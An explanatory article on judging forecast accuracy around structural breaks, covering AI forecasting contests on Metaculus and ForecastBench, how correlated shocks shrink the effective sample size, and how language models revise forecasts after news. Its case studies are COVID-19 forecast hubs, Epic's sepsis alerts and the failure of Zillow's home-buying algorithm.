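A robot can test a suspected change by trying another action, but someone who forecasts elections or oil prices has to wait for the outcome. Because a live forecast is recorded before anyone knows the outcome, neither the training data nor the choice of questions can leak the answer. Live records, such as Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts since 2025, are therefore cleaner evidence of accuracy than backtests. But nobody can schedule a structural break, and if little changes during a forecasting contest, its results are evidence only about stable periods.

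### Metaculus and ForecastBench in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasters, called bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A typical bot searches for news, passes it to one or more language models and combines their answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with the professionals'.

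For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every tournament that included professionals:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead |
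|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean 0.3% less. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, so the best individual forecasters are still people. Adding weaker bots to a team lowers its score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

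The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates its dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. In 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better.

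By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

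Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The Institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

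Neither the spring tournament report nor the Institute's July announcement includes calibration figures. A good Brier score only loosely limits how bad calibration can be. The expected score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and true frequencies, plus a part from uncertainty the forecaster couldn't remove. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts the best AI score on market questions in April 2026 at about 0.059, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters. A score of 0.059 rules out only a typical gap of more than √0.059, or about 24 percentage points. Users need better evidence to judge whether events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

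### Shocks inside the test windows

The spring tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. Midway through it, on 28 February, a US air campaign against Iran began and the Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping. *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the strait had carried about a fifth of the oil the world consumes and a similar share of traded liquefied natural gas. European gas prices nearly doubled. According to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026), oil flows through the strait fell from 16.1 million barrels a day to 1.9 million in March, and Qatar shipped no liquefied gas out of the Gulf until 10 May. The disruption was a lasting change for questions about energy, shipping or prices that resolved by May.

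The published spring scores don't show how accurate the bots were on questions whose answers the closure affected, and nobody appears to have published that breakdown. Metaculus broke the results down by type of question, and the bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones.

A failure on the questions affected by the closure could easily go unnoticed in the overall score. The 95% interval around the spring average of −1.25 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the closure affected 10 of the 99 questions, and scores on those varied as much as the rest, the bots would have had to trail by about 13 points on those ten for the difference to be statistically significant. That is two-thirds of their losing margin in the second quarter of 2025.

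A single surprising outcome can also decide a comparison this close. If the professionals give an event a 5% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.01/0.05) = −161 on that question. Over 99 questions, that lowers their average by 1.6 points, which is more than the whole spring gap.

The summer tournament's questions covered events from May to August, when the closure was already well known. They tested how well the bots forecast after the closure, which matters to anyone who uses them after a break, but not whether the bots would have predicted it. ForecastBench can't compare people with AI on either skill, because its superforecasters made their forecasts two years before the closure.

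Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes it as having about fifty questions, one of which asked whether the US would attack Iran. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, adds that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup by late August. De Neufville works with Preseen but still considers the results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. Because only one question covered the attack, a contestant could be badly wrong about the largest event of the season and still finish near the top.

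The clearest failures in live forecasting are forecasts of AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, and they resemble the errors that econometric theory predicts after a location shift. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. The forecaster's dilemma also applies to any list of failures chosen after the fact.

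Conditional questions, such as "if this policy changes, what will happen?", become important after a break. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters. Matching superforecasters on ordinary questions is therefore not enough reason to trust an AI system's advice on how to respond to a crisis.

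### How a common shock shrinks the sample

Live contests offer hundreds of questions, but one event can affect many of them at once. Suppose that an evaluator has n scores with variance σ² each, and that the average correlation between two scores is ρ. The variance of their mean is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent scores, the bracket would equal 1. The correlated scores therefore carry as much information about the mean as this number of independent ones:

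effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.05 between each pair, 500 questions have an effective sample size of 500 / 25.95, or about 19. That correlation would be too small to notice between two questions, but its effect adds up over nearly 125,000 pairs.

| Correlation between scores | 100 questions | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
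| 0.01 | 50 | 83 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so beyond a few hundred questions, adding more about the same period has almost no benefit.

An average correlation of 0.05 doesn't require much shared exposure. If half of the 500 questions depend on the price of oil, the scores on those questions have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the average over all pairs is 0.05.

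Suppose a language model's average Brier score rises from 0.16 before a break to 0.21 on 500 questions after it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the new average is 0.2/√500 = 0.009. The increase is then more than five standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence that the forecasts have got worse. If the scores are correlated and the effective sample is only 19, the standard error is 0.046. The increase is then about one standard error and could be due to bad luck on one event.

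The same arithmetic applies to a good record. In a year without a shock, a forecaster who always bets on the status quo does well on every question a shock would have affected. She was lucky that no shock came, and all those scores depend on that luck, but in that year's results it looks like skill. The evaluator can't estimate how correlated the scores are from one quiet year either, because the event that would have made them all bad together never happened.

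Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of the shared luck, since both face the same outcomes. It doesn't remove a difference in attitude towards change. All 65 of Metaculus's own bots in the spring tournament used the same prompt, which advised them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice in most years, and it gives every bot that follows it the same weakness in the others. (None of these bots was in the top-ten team that faced the professionals in spring.)

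An evaluator can group questions by the event they depend on and treat each group as roughly one observation. To learn more about how a system handles breaks, she needs more separate breaks, which a live contest can't supply on demand.

### Whether forecasts move enough when news arrives

After a break, a forecaster's old probabilities are out of date, and her accuracy depends largely on how far she revises them. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that inflation will exceed 5% this year. Then a strait closes, and she judges this news to be 12 times as likely in a year when inflation exceeds 5% as in one when it doesn't. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 12:4, a probability of 75%. If she gives the news only half its proper weight, by multiplying the odds by √12 instead of 12, she will reach only 46%.

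Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EVOLVECAST to measure how language models revise their forecasts after news. They collected 1,613 pairs, each containing a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a related news item. To find moments when something had changed, they looked for new comments by forecasters on the site, searched for articles from the preceding week, and kept the article closest in meaning to each comment. A language model forecast each question once without the news and once with the article's headline. The researchers compared the change in the model's confidence with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period.

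They used the crowd as the standard because the final outcome would be an unfair test of a single revision. A forecaster who lowered the probability of an unlikely event after discouraging news may have been right to do so at the time, even if the event eventually happened.

The six models tested were small and open, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Revisions to the models' stated confidence matched the direction of the crowd's revisions (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases, while random choice would match in a third. The revisions were also too small, and the models' forecasts were on average further from the crowd's after the news than before. Providing all the earlier news along with the latest item made the larger models slightly worse. Giving the models the crowd's forecast brought no measurable improvement.

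Part of this failure comes from the measurement. The models had to state their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, while the crowd's forecast could move by any amount, and the test counted even the smallest movement as a change. A model that correctly estimated a headline's effect at three percentage points would usually have had to repeat its old number and be marked wrong. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement with the crowd rose to 47% for one of the larger models and 49% for another. These models could therefore extract more from the news than their probabilities showed, though their answers were still wrong about half the time. The crowd had also read more than one headline, so some of its movement may have had other causes.

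These models are far smaller than the ones that now win contests, which also run many searches before they answer. EVOLVECAST therefore gives stronger support for measuring revisions than for the claim that current systems revise too little. Language models can also overreact to news. In the earlier test, headlines about a possible tariff rise led a model to predict one that never happened.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tracked several language models' predictions through the start of the Iran war. Asked early on how the conflict might end, the models predicted that diplomacy would succeed, and one answer cited the continuing talks as a sign that the US had not decided on immediate war. After attacks on energy infrastructure and the closure of the strait, they predicted a long and costly stalemate. This was a large revision, but the question was open-ended, so nobody can score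 the answers as probabilities or tell whether the models revised them early enough.

An evaluator can check for sluggish revisions without a human crowd. If a forecaster makes full use of each piece of news, her last revision should not help predict her next one. A forecast that rises from 20% to 35%, 50%, 63% and 75% may just reflect a run of bad news, but if the same pattern appears across many unrelated questions, each step was probably too small. This check works before any outcome is known, so it is useful in the weeks after a break. The questions must be unrelated because a single worsening crisis can produce a run of justified revisions in hundreds of forecasts.

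### Epidemic forecasts during the COVID-19 waves

Forecasts made during the pandemic are better documented than those for the one large shock in the 2026 contests, which has no published scores. From 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and government groups before the outcomes were known. Most of the models were statistical or epidemiological, and some used machine learning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates the forecasts of new cases, which covered every state and all 3,143 counties. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the reported case counts fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

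Hospital planners care most about those weeks. Three waves with the same result are more convincing than one, but the number of counties adds little evidence because the same waves hit most of them at about the same time.

Forecasts of influenza hospitalisations show a milder version of the problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports the coverage of 95% intervals from an ensemble that combined many teams' forecasts:

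| Season | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% |

These are averages over whole seasons, and coverage was worse when hospitalisations were changing fast. Between October 2022 and January 2023, as admissions surged and peaked, only one model kept its coverage above 80%. That model relied on human judgment, but with many models compared, one might have done this by luck. Nearly all the models were overconfident, which the evaluation attributes partly to a lack of comparable past data, since the hospitalisation figures were new.

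The COVID-19 forecasts were also consistently too low while the epidemic was growing and too high while it was shrinking. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found that forecasts underestimated the start of waves and overshot their peaks. In the paper's examples, the observed peaks still fell inside the four-week forecast intervals, but some of those intervals were extremely wide. One forecast for Victoria had a wide interval because of a single model, which the team kept in the ensemble because they considered it consistent with the data, though highly uncertain.

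Researchers have documented the loss of coverage and the direction of the errors well, but they can only infer the cause. Forecasts that extrapolate the latest trend will be too low when a wave takes off and too high when it turns, even if the mechanism of transmission never changes. Omicron is closer to a structural break because the new variant spread differently, but behaviour, public-health rules and testing also changed during these waves. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers one such period, the start of the second wave in October 2020, when both countries were changing their restrictions and testing strategies.

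The researchers in that study filed their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they couldn't choose the period or the scores afterwards to suit the results. The thirteen teams' prediction intervals again covered fewer outcomes than they should have. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons. Deaths follow infections by weeks, so recent case numbers help forecasters predict deaths. Forecasters of cases have no such advance signal, and a break appears in case data before it appears in death data.

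### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when that risk passes a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts before and after the first wave of COVID-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

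A count of alerts doesn't measure how many were false, so the rise alone doesn't establish that the model broke down. There are at least three possible explanations for it.

One explanation is that hospitals postponed planned operations, which removed many patients with a low risk of sepsis. If 9 of every 100 patients used to trigger an alert, and the 35 who left were all among the other 91, the share would have risen to 9 in 65, or 14%. That accounts for less than half of the increase. The total number of alerts also rose, so some of the increase must have come from new alerts.

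The new alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) examined records from five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022 and found sepsis caused by COVID-19 in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test. In the first months, a third of the patients with this form of sepsis died, compared with about 14.5% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis, so an alert for a patient with COVID-19 sepsis was a valid warning of danger.

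Or the new alerts may have been misleading, because a virus now often caused fever and fast breathing. If a hospital uses the alert to decide who needs antibiotics quickly, an alert for viral sepsis may lead staff to give the wrong treatment. The pandemic brought a covariate shift if the target is any sepsis and the symptoms indicated it as well as before, but a concept shift if the target is bacterial sepsis, because the same symptoms now indicated it less often. Whether the alerts count as a success could therefore depend on which definition of sepsis the evaluation uses.

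To decide between these explanations, a hospital would need to compare how many alerted patients had the target condition in samples from before and after the change. This takes time because doctors often confirm diagnoses later. The number of alerts is available immediately, and a cumulative-sum chart would have detected a jump from 9% to 21% within days. The alarm would have been justified whatever the cause, because staff had to respond to 43% more alerts during an emergency.

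### Zillow's home purchases in 2021

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It used an algorithm to predict what each home would sell for several months later. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, called Zillow Offers, and cut a quarter of its staff.

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. It lost about $304 million that quarter after paying more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. According to GeekWire, its stock of unsold homes grew from 3,142 to 9,790, so the loss comes to about $31,000 per unsold home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 of these homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by very roughly 8%.

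The cause is less certain. Zillow first paused its purchases and blamed a shortage of labour. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* names a second reason, that the business needed too much capital. In a letter to shareholders, Barton partly blamed the pandemic, which had first frozen the housing market and then driven prices up sharply. These are Zillow's own explanations to its investors, and it had reasons to prefer some to others.

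Zillow lost money even though house prices had not fallen. Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*, notes that a national index rose by nearly 20% in the year to August, the largest annual increase on record. A break in the growth rate could explain the loss. If the algorithm expected prices to keep rising by 20% a year and they stopped rising, its six-month forecasts would have been about 9.5% too high. GeekWire does describe the market as cooling at the time.

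A forecaster in Zillow's position can also overpay without any break. Suppose its predictions are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5%, and it offers each owner the predicted price. Owners who know what their homes are worth will accept only when the offer is too high. Positive errors average about 0.8 standard deviations, so the forecaster would overpay by an average of 4% on the homes it bought. If the market became harder to predict and the standard deviation doubled, it would overpay by 8%, even though its average error across all the homes it valued was still zero.

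A labour shortage would have made either problem worse, because homes that wait longer for renovation are exposed to price changes for longer and their prices have to be forecast further ahead. Buying three homes for every one sold also increased the exposure. A change in the national market affects thousands of homes at once, so the forecast errors don't average out when a company owns more of them.

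Later results fit Barton's account of errors in both directions. GeekWire reported in early 2022 that write-downs for the last two quarters came to $405 million, $160 million less than the midpoint of Zillow's forecast range, because homes sold for more than the company expected. Zillow had overestimated resale prices in the summer and then underestimated them in the autumn. It still lost $881 million on the business in 2021.

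This pattern fits either growing uncertainty or an overcorrection by the company after a run of bad errors, and it counts somewhat against a simple one-way shift. To separate the explanations, an analyst would have to compare Zillow's forecasts with the eventual sale prices of all the homes it valued, including those whose owners declined its offers. If the forecasts for those homes were also too high, the algorithm had missed a change in the market. If they were too low, the losses came at least partly from which offers owners accepted.
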